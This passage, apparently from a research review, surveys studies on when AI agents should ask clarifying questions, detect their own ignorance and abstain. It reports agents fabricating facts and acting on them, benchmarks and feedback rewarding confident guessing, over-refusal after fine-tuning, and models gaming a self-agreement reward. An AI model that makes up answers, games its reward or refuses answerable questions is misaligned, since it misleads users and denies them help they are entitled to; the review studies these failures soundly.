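When users could correct it, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions and did slightly better. The information-gain version hardly changed its behaviour.

The benefit of asking was modest throughout. The same model scored 0.495 when it answered without asking anything. With a tighter limit, REVOIR scored 0.537 after about two questions, so the first two questions brought most of the improvement and the next three or four added little.

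Ordinary models didn't make this trade-off well. GPT-5.4-mini was tested with ReAct, a common prompting method in which a model writes out its reasoning before each action. At reasoning efforts above low, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not steadily improve. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether the user could help. These tests used small models, so the flagship models of late 2026 may behave differently.

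Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it answered directly than with any method that asked questions, because its direct answers covered several meanings at once. For the Santa question, it listed four versions of the story and who was in each. The scoring favoured this approach by not penalising length, but covering several meanings is still a real alternative to both guessing and asking. An office agent could say which form applies if the supplier sells goods and which applies if it sells services. The employee would have to read a longer answer but wouldn't have to reply.

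A language model played the user in all of these conversations. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user brushed off some of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." It is less clear that real users would correct errors as the simulated user did. People who were asked to imagine being the user, and to say whether the final answer would have satisfied them, accepted 10 of 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Six of those 10 conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore let more errors pass, which would make guessing less attractive than REVOIR calculates.

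The game also ends with the conversation, so REVOIR doesn't count a question's benefit to the next user. It can therefore justify clarifying questions but undervalues requests for teaching. In step 3, an agent could add the expected benefit to later tasks, but it would need to estimate n.

### High stakes and low stakes

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had proposed a similar method a few months earlier. Their agent also estimates what the user might want and simulates replies, and it asks the best question only if

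(expected value of the best action after the reply) − (value of the best action now) > cost of the question

It is simpler than REVOIR. It only asks questions with a fixed set of replies, applies the same penalty to each question, and doesn't account for the possibility that the user might correct it afterwards.

Dong and colleagues mainly wanted to improve on confidence thresholds, where an agent asks until it is, for example, 90% sure. A threshold can work very well for one kind of task. If the teacher is always right and the answer will be used only once, the rule at the start of this section is itself a threshold, since the agent should ask whenever p is below 1 − c/L. But the right threshold changes with L, so an agent that does many kinds of work would need a different one for each.

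Their experiment mixed two guessing games. In one, the agent had to identify an animal from 100 candidates for a reward of 1. In the other, it had to diagnose a patient from 15 conditions for a reward of 10. In one example, each question reduced the reward by 0.05. After nine questions, the agent was 90% sure that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome. An agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped there and given the wrong diagnosis. Another question was still worth 0.70, so the new method kept asking and reached the right diagnosis, constipation, after 13 questions. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions because another was worth no more than the 0.05 deduction. It correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55% sure. The threshold agent asked 17 questions and gave the same answer.

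The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across these games, a flight-booking task and a shopping task, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task and the method needed no tuning. Its largest advantage was 1.36 points, in the guessing games with a penalty of 0.05 per question, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with the method and 3.65 with the best alternative.

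The agent that asked only when it expected to gain did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38, while a well-chosen threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. If its estimates had been accurate, it should not, on average, have lost by asking. The model probably overestimated how much the replies would help. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities reasonably accurate for animals and less so for medical conditions. A rule for asking depends on accurate estimates, and errors in them do the most harm when the penalty is high.

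### Searching before asking

The agent may not need anyone's help, because the answer could be in the accounts folder. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that can search for missing information, ask a person for it, or work on other parts of the task.

An agent doesn't know in advance whether the folder contains the answer. Let h be the probability that it does, and s the probability that one search finds the answer if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

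h × s × (1 − s)^k / (1 − h + h × (1 − s)^k)

If h is 0.6 and s is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer was never there.

A successful search makes a question unnecessary. Suppose a question carries a penalty of 2 and a search a penalty of 0.5. The first search avoids 0.6 of the question's penalty on average, which is more than 0.5, so it is worth making. If it fails, a second search would avoid only 0.43, so the agent should ask.

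That calculation leaves out waiting. In Wang and colleagues' model, time passes in periods, and the person is available only some of the time. The model assigns separate penalties to each period the task is unfinished, to notifying the person, and to the time they take to answer. The agent can keep searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

They give an example with the same h and s for an agent that has nothing else to do. Delay costs 1 per period, an answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. If notifying the person costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits, until five searches have failed. If notifying costs 3, the agent should search once before asking. If notifying costs 8, it should search up to three times before asking.

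Asking sooner can be better when the agent has other work to do, because a person can answer while the agent works, whereas searching would interrupt that work. Suppose the office agent still has to check the amounts on the invoice. It should ask the clerk about the form now and check the amounts while it waits. If it has finished everything else, it loses less by searching the folder first.

Wang and colleagues work through a case where one search settles whether the records hold the answer, and the chance that they do is 50%. With no other work, the agent's best plan is to search first, and the person ends up answering half the time. With one period of work left, the best plan is to ask immediately, and the person answers 75% of the time. Asking more makes the best use of everyone's time in the second case, so a low number of questions isn't a reliable sign of a good agent.

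### Several agents and one person

If an office has several agents but only one accounts clerk, every question delays the others. Each agent could give its own question a priority score, and the clerk could answer the highest first, but Wang and colleagues proved that no score based only on the agent's own task is always optimal.

Their proof uses three tasks. Task A is urgent, and there is a 75% chance that a search will find what it needs. Task B is less urgent, and a search has a 10% chance. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can help. The total expected costs are:

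| Tasks waiting | Person answers A first | Person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When there are only two tasks, A and B, the person should answer A first because it is urgent. If a third task, C, is added, the person should answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed. Starting with A would probably leave both B and C waiting for answers. If the person starts with B instead, the agent can search for A's answer and will probably find it, which leaves the person free for C.

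Working out the best plan for a large group takes too long, so Wang and colleagues solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. The difference between a pair's loss and the two separate losses is the loss from sharing a person. Suppose two agents can do nothing until they get an answer, one loses 4 per period of delay and the other loses 1, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a loss of 2. The method adds up these losses over all the pairs to estimate the total loss under each plan, and a central controller picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

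In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

Those rules are crude baselines. The researchers also tried agents that each chose sensibly between searching and asking but ignored one another. Coordination saved only 1.1% compared with these agents, so in a small group nearly all the benefit comes from sensible individual choices. Coordination matters more as the group grows, and it saved 12% with 48 tasks.

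A trial with real language models had a similar result. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol chose suppliers for a buyer who hadn't said how soon the goods had to arrive. When searches were expensive and the buyer was available a quarter of the time, agents that coordinated saved 11% compared with agents that ignored one another, though the saving varied widely across only ten runs. When searches were expensive but the buyer was always available, coordination saved nothing, because every agent could ask the buyer.

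In the model, the person's answers and the search results are always correct. In the trial, a script stood in for the person and returned the true deadline. If a clerk were sometimes wrong, asking would be worth less, and an agent might benefit from searching even after getting an answer. The agents also never act on a guess. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation, since a real agent could act on its best guess and redo the work if the guess was wrong.

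Reuse is missing here too, because each answer helps only the task that prompted the question. If five agents are waiting to find out which form Norwegian suppliers fill in, one reply from the clerk could unblock all five, so that question should move to the front of the queue.

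## Do language models know when they do not know, and does training reward saying so?

All the last section's rules for when to ask depend on an estimate of how likely the agent's answer is to be right. If the office agent is certain of the wrong form, it will name that form and won't ask anyone to teach it the right one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The instruction had no effect, though anyone who saw all three dates would have realised that the model was guessing.

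### Detecting ignorance

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows something is to have it state its confidence, or say "I don't know" when its confidence is below a certain level. This takes almost no extra computing, but the model generates its stated confidence as text, just as it generates the answer, and the confidence can be as wrong as the answer.

Another way is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, as with the birthday. This takes more computing and misses mistakes the model makes every time. It can also raise false alarms when a question is ambiguous or has many good answers.

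Developers can also measure a model's confidence from inside the network. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of the letter B shows how confident the model is in option B. This is harder with free text, because the probability is spread over the many ways to word a right answer. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity also carries information about whether its answer is right.

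These signals are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Suppose the office agent answers 200 questions, 100 with a confidence of 90% and 100 with a confidence of 60%. If it is calibrated, about 90 answers in the first group and 60 in the second are right. If only 70 in the first group are right, the agent is overconfident in that group. In the office example, where a question was a fifth as bad as an error, the agent should answer when its confidence is above 80%. It would answer the whole first group and make 30 errors instead of about 10.

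To know when to ask, the agent needs to be not only calibrated but also more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose the calibrated agent had given a confidence of 75% for all 200 questions and got the same 150 right. Its calibration would be perfect, but it would ask about all 200, including the 150 it could have answered.

Pre-training seems to produce good calibration, at least on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to the options closely matched how often they were right. After reinforcement learning, they matched less closely.

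### Why models make up facts

A model can be well calibrated on a list of options and still make things up when it has to write the answer itself. To explain this, Kalai and colleagues show how to turn any language model into a judge of whether a statement is valid. The judge accepts a statement if the model would produce it with more than a certain probability. Its test is an equal mix of valid statements from the training text and random plausible errors. For a model fresh from pre-training, they prove that

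rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The last two terms are usually small. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and only two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". δ measures one way the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and ordinary pre-training brings it close to zero. If the judge gets 10% of such statements wrong, the model will therefore produce a false one at least about 19% of the time.

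The judge does worst on facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from other words, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will make up at least about 20% of birthdays. This holds even if the text has no errors and many examples of "I don't know". A company's rules about supplier forms are often as arbitrary, and most never appear in the training text.

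These limits apply to models that have had only pre-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never make anything up if it used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could in principle move a language model toward this, so they ask why models still make things up.

### Why guessing wins on most tests

They answer that developers judge models by tests that work like school exams. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

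To change this, the test can subtract t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the tester wants the model to have before it answers. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. If t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance scores −0.2, so the model should abstain. The office agent's threshold of 80% corresponds to a penalty of 4.

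Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40, and the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. Their total scores would be:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | −44 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which ask hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. The exception is WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, the grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply with some made-up content.

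Kalai, Nachum and colleagues returned to the problem the next year in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). The paper compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. When told to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, so its abstentions had hidden some of what it knew.

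This argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much of the guessing is caused by the tests. Developers can train a model to abstain even if that lowers its scores, and some evidently do.

### Checking whether two answers agree

The *Nature* article also tests a simple way to detect ignorance. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers tried this on four leading models from 2025. They report scores with a penalty of 0 and a penalty of 1, and the difference between the two gives the share of wrong answers. The results, in percent, were roughly:

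| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with check | Wrong with check | Declined with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Without the check, three of the models almost never declined to answer, although they got between 28% and 47% of the questions wrong. The check cut wrong answers by at least a third in every model and by about two-thirds in three of them, which shows that the models could have detected many of their errors. It also removed some right answers, so every model's accuracy fell, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

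The remaining errors are a bigger problem for Kashyap's proposal. Between 9% and 20% of all answers were wrong even though the model had given two consistent answers. An agent that relied on this check would not ask for help with any of those questions.

Kalai and colleagues also propose that tests state their scoring in the question, which they call an open rubric. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports the effect of telling the four models that abstaining would earn partial credit equivalent to a penalty of 1 for errors. Without the consistency check, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, while the other two models improved less. All four abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but they still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the check, which is worse than it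 would have scored by declining every question.

The researchers acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real requests. But an employer could put one in the office agent's standing instructions. The results suggest that doing so would help, but the agent would still answer too often when errors are serious.

### How current models compare

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and declining to answer carries no penalty.

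In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. Together with its main score, this means it gets about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong, and declines or partly answers the rest. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right but about 22% wrong, so when it doesn't know the answer, it gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time.

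Fable 5.1 would lead by about nine points on an exam that counted only right answers. With a penalty of 3 for each error, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Gemini 4 Carbon is also better suited to Kashyap's proposal, because its behaviour usually shows where it needs teaching. An agent built on Fable 5.1 would know more but would give its users far fewer chances to teach it what it doesn't know.

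Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Earlier in 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed for the previous version of the benchmark was 17%, from Grok 4.20, but the questions have changed since then. A low rate doesn't by itself mean that a model can identify which questions it would answer correctly, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

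Grading has changed a little since Kalai and colleagues complained about it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience is now one of the nine tests in the company's main ranking of models, so a developer can fall in a prominent ranking if its model makes things up. But with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model still raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, while the office agent should ask unless it is at least 80% sure.

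### Does human feedback favour confidence?

Tests affect which models developers release, but human feedback changes the models' weights. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards confident replies whether or not they are right.

A rater might have to choose between a reply that names a form for the Norwegian supplier and one that says "I don't know". If the rater can't check whether the form is right, the first reply looks more helpful. If raters usually choose it, training will make the language model more likely to name a form. A rater who knew the form was wrong would probably prefer "I don't know".

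Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real raters favor confident errors over honest admissions of ignorance. A good experiment would have people compare the two and let only some of them look up the answer. The GPT-4 charts are consistent with such a bias, since the model's calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. But the charts cover only multiple-choice questions, and they don't separate the effect of raters' preferences from the other effects of training.

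However, Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on preferences reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters may be better at spotting these than a made-up form number. If so, human feedback could remove well-known falsehoods and still encourage guesses about obscure facts, which an office agent most needs to ask about.

A reward model can learn to prefer admissions of ignorance from training comparisons that favor them. Making those comparisons requires someone to know whether the language model's answer to each question is right.

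### Training a model to abstain

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built such comparisons for Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model that almost never said "I don't know". They had it answer each of nearly 90,000 trivia questions ten times. They counted a question as known if all ten answers were right. Otherwise they counted it as unknown and made a standard refusal the correct reply. This produced an "Idk" ("I don't know") dataset.

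They then tried several ways to use it. The simplest was a prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know, with no training at all. They also fine-tuned the model to imitate the correct replies, and trained it with DPO on pairs of replies. For a known question, the better reply in each pair was a right answer and the worse one was a refusal. For an unknown question, the better reply was a refusal and the worse one was a wrong answer. Finally, they used the same kind of pairs to train a reward model, which chose the best of ten replies. On 11,313 test questions, the results were:

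| Method | Right answers | Correct refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37% | 30% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning | 29% | 46% | 75% |
| DPO | 39% | 39% | 78% |
| Reward model picks from ten replies | 38% | 41% | 79% |

The reward model gave the best total, so reward models don't have to favour confident errors. But a program made the comparisons by checking replies against an answer key, and no such key exists for most of what people ask an office agent.

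Fine-tuning had a serious side effect called over-refusal, where a model declines questions it can answer. The model had answered 45% of the test questions correctly ten times out of ten, but after fine-tuning it refused more than two-fifths of these, or 19% of all the test questions. DPO and the reward model reduced the problem.

Over-refusal is worse for an agent that asks to be taught than for one that only declines to answer, because each needless request takes up someone's time and may lead the agent to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

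The model over-refused partly because the researchers set a strict standard for "known". A question it got right nine times out of ten counted as unknown, although with an 80% threshold it should answer. Lowering the standard made the model answer more questions but judge less accurately which ones it knew. Cheng and colleagues also trained a version that takes its level of caution from the prompt, similar to an open rubric, so a user could adjust it without retraining.

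The list of unknown questions also has to be made with the model being trained. When the researchers trained Llama on a list made with a different model, Baichuan2, Llama refused about four-fifths of the questions it could reliably answer, partly because the Baichuan2 list contained many more refusals. An agent that keeps learning could have a similar problem, because its own list goes out of date. A model trained to decline questions about Norwegian suppliers might keep declining them after the clerk has taught it the answer.

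Some kinds of ignorance are much easier to detect than others. With only the prompt, Llama declined about 54% of the trivia questions it didn't reliably know, but 92% of the questions about made-up things in another dataset. The Norwegian form is probably closer to the trivia, because the agent has read about Norway, tax forms and similar companies and can produce a plausible answer.

### Learning from its own agreement

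*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) introduced a newer method that needs no answer key. A model wrote tasks that it judged it could or could not do, then judged each task eight more times. The reward was the share of these eight judgements that agreed with the majority. For example, if six of the eight judgements were "feasible", the reward was 0.75. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to produce tasks and judgements with higher agreement.

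The researchers tested this on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In one test, each model again wrote tasks it considered feasible or infeasible, and its later judgments of those tasks had to match. Llama's accuracy rose from 34% to 43% over 30 rounds of training, and Qwen's from 39% to 48%. The other test used 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from an existing dataset. Llama's F1 score, which combines the share of relevant questions a model identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct, rose from 56 to 63, and Qwen's from 62 to 68.

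The second test is more convincing because its labels didn't come from the model, but the gains there were modest. A model can also earn the reward by agreeing with itself when it is wrong. If all eight judgements are that the office agent can identify the right Norwegian form, the reward is 1 even if the agent can't. The models also learned to write tasks that were too easy or too complex, because these produced more agreement, so Kale and Dhami added filters to remove such tasks.

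Recognising a question that nobody can answer also gives an agent nothing to learn, unlike recognising one that the accounts clerk could answer.

Neither training method covers what should happen after the model recognises that it doesn't know. In the standard refusal in Cheng and colleagues' dataset, the model says that the question is beyond its knowledge and that it is not sure of the answer, and the exchange ends there. Their scoring program identifies refusals by their wording, so if the model had replied to an unknown question with "Who in accounts would know?", the program would have marked it as a wrong answer. KnowRL rewards the model once it has judged the task, before anyone could offer help. A model can therefore do well under both methods without asking a question or using a reply.

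## How well do AI agents ask, and can they be trained to ask better?

A model that has learned to abstain still has to learn to ask. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) taught this to an early dialogue program, which answered a simulated teacher's questions about films using a database of facts, such as who starred in *Forrest Gump*. The researchers made the questions hard by misspelling words, leaving the program to work out which of many facts mattered, or hiding facts it needed. Depending on the problem, the program could ask what the teacher meant, ask which fact was relevant, or say, "I don't know. What's the answer?"

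That last reply is very close to what Kashyap proposed a year later. The teacher supplied the answer, moved on to other topics, and then repeated the question to see whether the program had learned. The best accuracy in ten runs was:

| What the program lacked | Never asked | Asked in training and in the test |
|---|---|---|
| A readable question | 75.4% | 88.9% |
| Knowledge of which fact mattered | 88.3% | 98.5% |
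| The one fact that answers the question | 33.9% | 88.4% |
| Every fact about the answer | under 1% | 88.5% |
| Every fact about the person or film in the question | under 1% | 63.9% |

In the last row, the program still got more than a third of the questions wrong, even though the teacher had given the answer earlier in the same conversation. It had to connect the reply with a name it had never seen. Programs could also become dependent on help. One that always asked in training but couldn't ask in the test got 64.0% of the misspelled questions right, fewer than the program that had never asked.

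A real teacher would tire of constant questions, so the researchers also added a penalty for asking. The program gained 1 point for a right final answer, lost 1 for a wrong one, and lost c for asking, with c between 0 and 2. A wrong answer therefore leaves it 2 points worse off than a right one, so by the earlier rule for an answer that the agent uses once, it should ask when c is less than twice the rise in its chance of being right. The program learned by trial and error when to ask, and it behaved much as the rule predicts. As c rose, programs with missing facts, which had more to gain from asking, kept asking for longer than programs with all the facts.

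The result held up with human teachers hired online. When the program lacked the one fact it needed, it got 79.7% of the questions right if it could ask and 30.8% if it never asked. But the teachers were examiners who already had the answers. The researchers also decided in advance what kind of question the program could ask, and allowed it only one per conversation.

### When agents lack information

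Today's agents can phrase any question, but they don't always ask when they should. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies situations where an agent is likely to act on something it has made up. Such an action can conflict with the agent's instructions, the record of its past actions, or what it currently sees. The researchers gave many models the same snapshot of each situation, taken just before the risky decision, and had another model judge what each did next.

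In one snapshot, an agent needs a list of the people at a company meeting. A colleague replies by asking which department organised the meeting, which the agent has no information about. A DeepSeek model answered that it was the engineering department, and GPT-4o also answered as if it knew. Gemini 2.5 Flash said it was stuck and asked for help from the user who had given it the task. The user was a sensible choice of teacher, since the colleague had just shown that they didn't know either.

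On snapshots of this kind, models made up an answer 27% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. They acted on something unsupported in 5% to 49% of cases with unclear or misleading instructions, and in 35% to 65% of cases where the goal was impossible. These figures don't show how often agents fail in ordinary work, because the researchers picked moments when failure was likely. The judge agreed with human labels only about 76% of the time, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

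Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude chatbot in April and May 2026. They found that something slowed the user's progress in 49.7% of the conversations. In 42.0% of those, or about one in five of all conversations, the user made a vague request and the model misread it.

A clarifying question could have prevented many of these misreadings, but the researchers also counted rounds of clarification as friction. An agent that asked more questions could therefore show more friction even if its users got better results.

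Users often taught the model without being asked. In about half of the conversations with friction, they corrected the model or supplied what it was missing. When they corrected a factual error, 76.8% of the conversations had a productive outcome, in which the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. This is encouraging for Kashyap because it suggests that people will teach when they need a good result and know what is wrong. However, a Claude model did the labelling, Shao and colleagues saw only summaries of groups of conversations, and their data exclude Anthropic's agent products.

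Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers one of those products, the programming agent Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. The software company Cosmic reports that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

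Anthropic also had Claude classify why each side stopped the work. The most common reasons were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
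| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent mostly asked for decisions, test results and permission, while users usually interrupted to tell it things it didn't know or had got wrong. It probably should have asked to be taught some of these things, but it may not have known it was missing anything. Waiting for an interruption can waste a lot of work. Each instruction to Claude Code sets off about ten actions on average, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

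Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The counts don't show whether each question was worth asking.

### Rewarding a useful question

Telling a model to ask when something is unclear can work badly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, gave a Qwen model with 7 billion weights questions about financial tables. When the prompt let it choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. Fine-tuning it on about 1,300 example conversations improved its answers, but it then never asked for clarification. Extra reasoning effort isn't a reliable fix either, since it did little to make GPT-5.4-mini ask in the REVOIR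 tests.

The researchers' own method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning. For each question, the model has five conversations with GPT-4o, which plays a user who knows the question's intended meaning. In each, the model can ask up to three times before it answers. Training then makes the model's behavior in the more successful conversations more likely.

Part of the reward is for the final answer, with a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its words match the right answer. Another part is for each clarifying question, and depends on how much the user's reply helps:

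reward = 0.3 × [log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)]

P is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the right answer. In one of the researchers' examples, a table listed a company's tax losses for both 2018 and 2019, and the user asked for the amount without naming a year. Suppose the frozen copy initially gives the right figure a probability of 20%. If the model asks which year the user means and the reply raises the probability to 80%, the reward is 0.3 × log 4, or about 0.42. If it asks for "more context" and the reply raises the probability only to 22%, the reward is about 0.03. An untrained model given this example asked for more context, the user only restated the question, and the model gave the wrong figure.

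This reward can't teach a model when to ask, because an attempt with no question gets no reward of this kind, good or bad. CIGAsk therefore adds a separate reward for the choice:

| | Asks at least once | Answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The model gets nothing extra for answering a clear question directly, so it can't collect this bonus by never asking. Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn to measure its effect. The score for answers runs from 0 to 1.

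| Rewards besides the final answer | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Only the reply reward | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Only the choice reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The choice reward made the model ask much more often. The reply reward made its questions more useful and raised the answer score from 0.700 to 0.768 in conversations where the model asked.

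The fully trained model still asks too much. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About six in ten of its requests would therefore be unnecessary. The choice reward also requires someone to label every training question as clear or ambiguous.

A method published a few months earlier needs no such labels. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. After each of the agent's actions, the small model could ask the user a question or stay silent. Its reward was the increase in the average per-token log-probability of a written statement of the user's true goal.

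The model gets zero reward for asking nothing and can get a negative reward for a pointless question, because the exchange adds distracting text and makes the goal harder to predict. One reward can therefore cover both when to ask and what to ask. The simulated user also had to avoid revealing its goal in reply to vague questions, because otherwise the model could earn the reward without learning to ask good ones.

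Across five agents, the small model raised the average share of completed tasks from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model with almost five times as many weights asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the share to 23.0%. But the gains are uncertain because the tests used only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With the agent that the researchers studied most closely, the improvement on airline tasks was equivalent to completing one or two more.

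Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent based on a language model's rating of each question. The agent then did worse than with no questions, completing 13.2% of tasks instead of 15.4%. A question can look good to a judge and still get no useful information from the user. Learning from human feedback has the same problem if people rate questions without seeing what the replies lead to.

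Deng and colleagues computed the probabilities with the model being trained, whose judgements change as it learns, while CIGAsk uses a frozen copy. When the CIGAsk researchers used the model being trained instead, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of the ambiguous questions. Deng and colleagues' training was stable without a frozen copy, so the problem may depend on the task or on the other rewards.

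### Patient and impatient users

Both methods assume that the user keeps answering. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the user may stop answering, and then tested their assistant on real people.

Each task began with a detailed description of a photograph. Up to 15 details were removed, and the rest was rewritten as a short request for an image. The assistant asked a simulated user about the missing details and then wrote a full description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of the missing details that it recovered. A patient user answered every question, while an impatient one stopped at a random point and answered about two-thirds on average.

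With a patient user and one question per missing detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details. After training with patient users it recovered 78.2%, and after training with impatient users 76.4%. Nearly all of the improvement came from asking, since all three assistants recovered between 13% and 19% when they couldn't ask questions.

Training an assistant with impatient users showed no clear advantage, although the researchers had expected it to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. When tested with impatient users, the assistant trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. Both assistants stopped too early when they could decide how much to ask, which reduced the share of details they recovered by 7 to 13 percentage points.

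For the human test, 76 people each looked at six photographs, described them in their own words, and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. Half of the rounds used the untrained assistant and half used the one that had trained with patient users. The averages per round were:

| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
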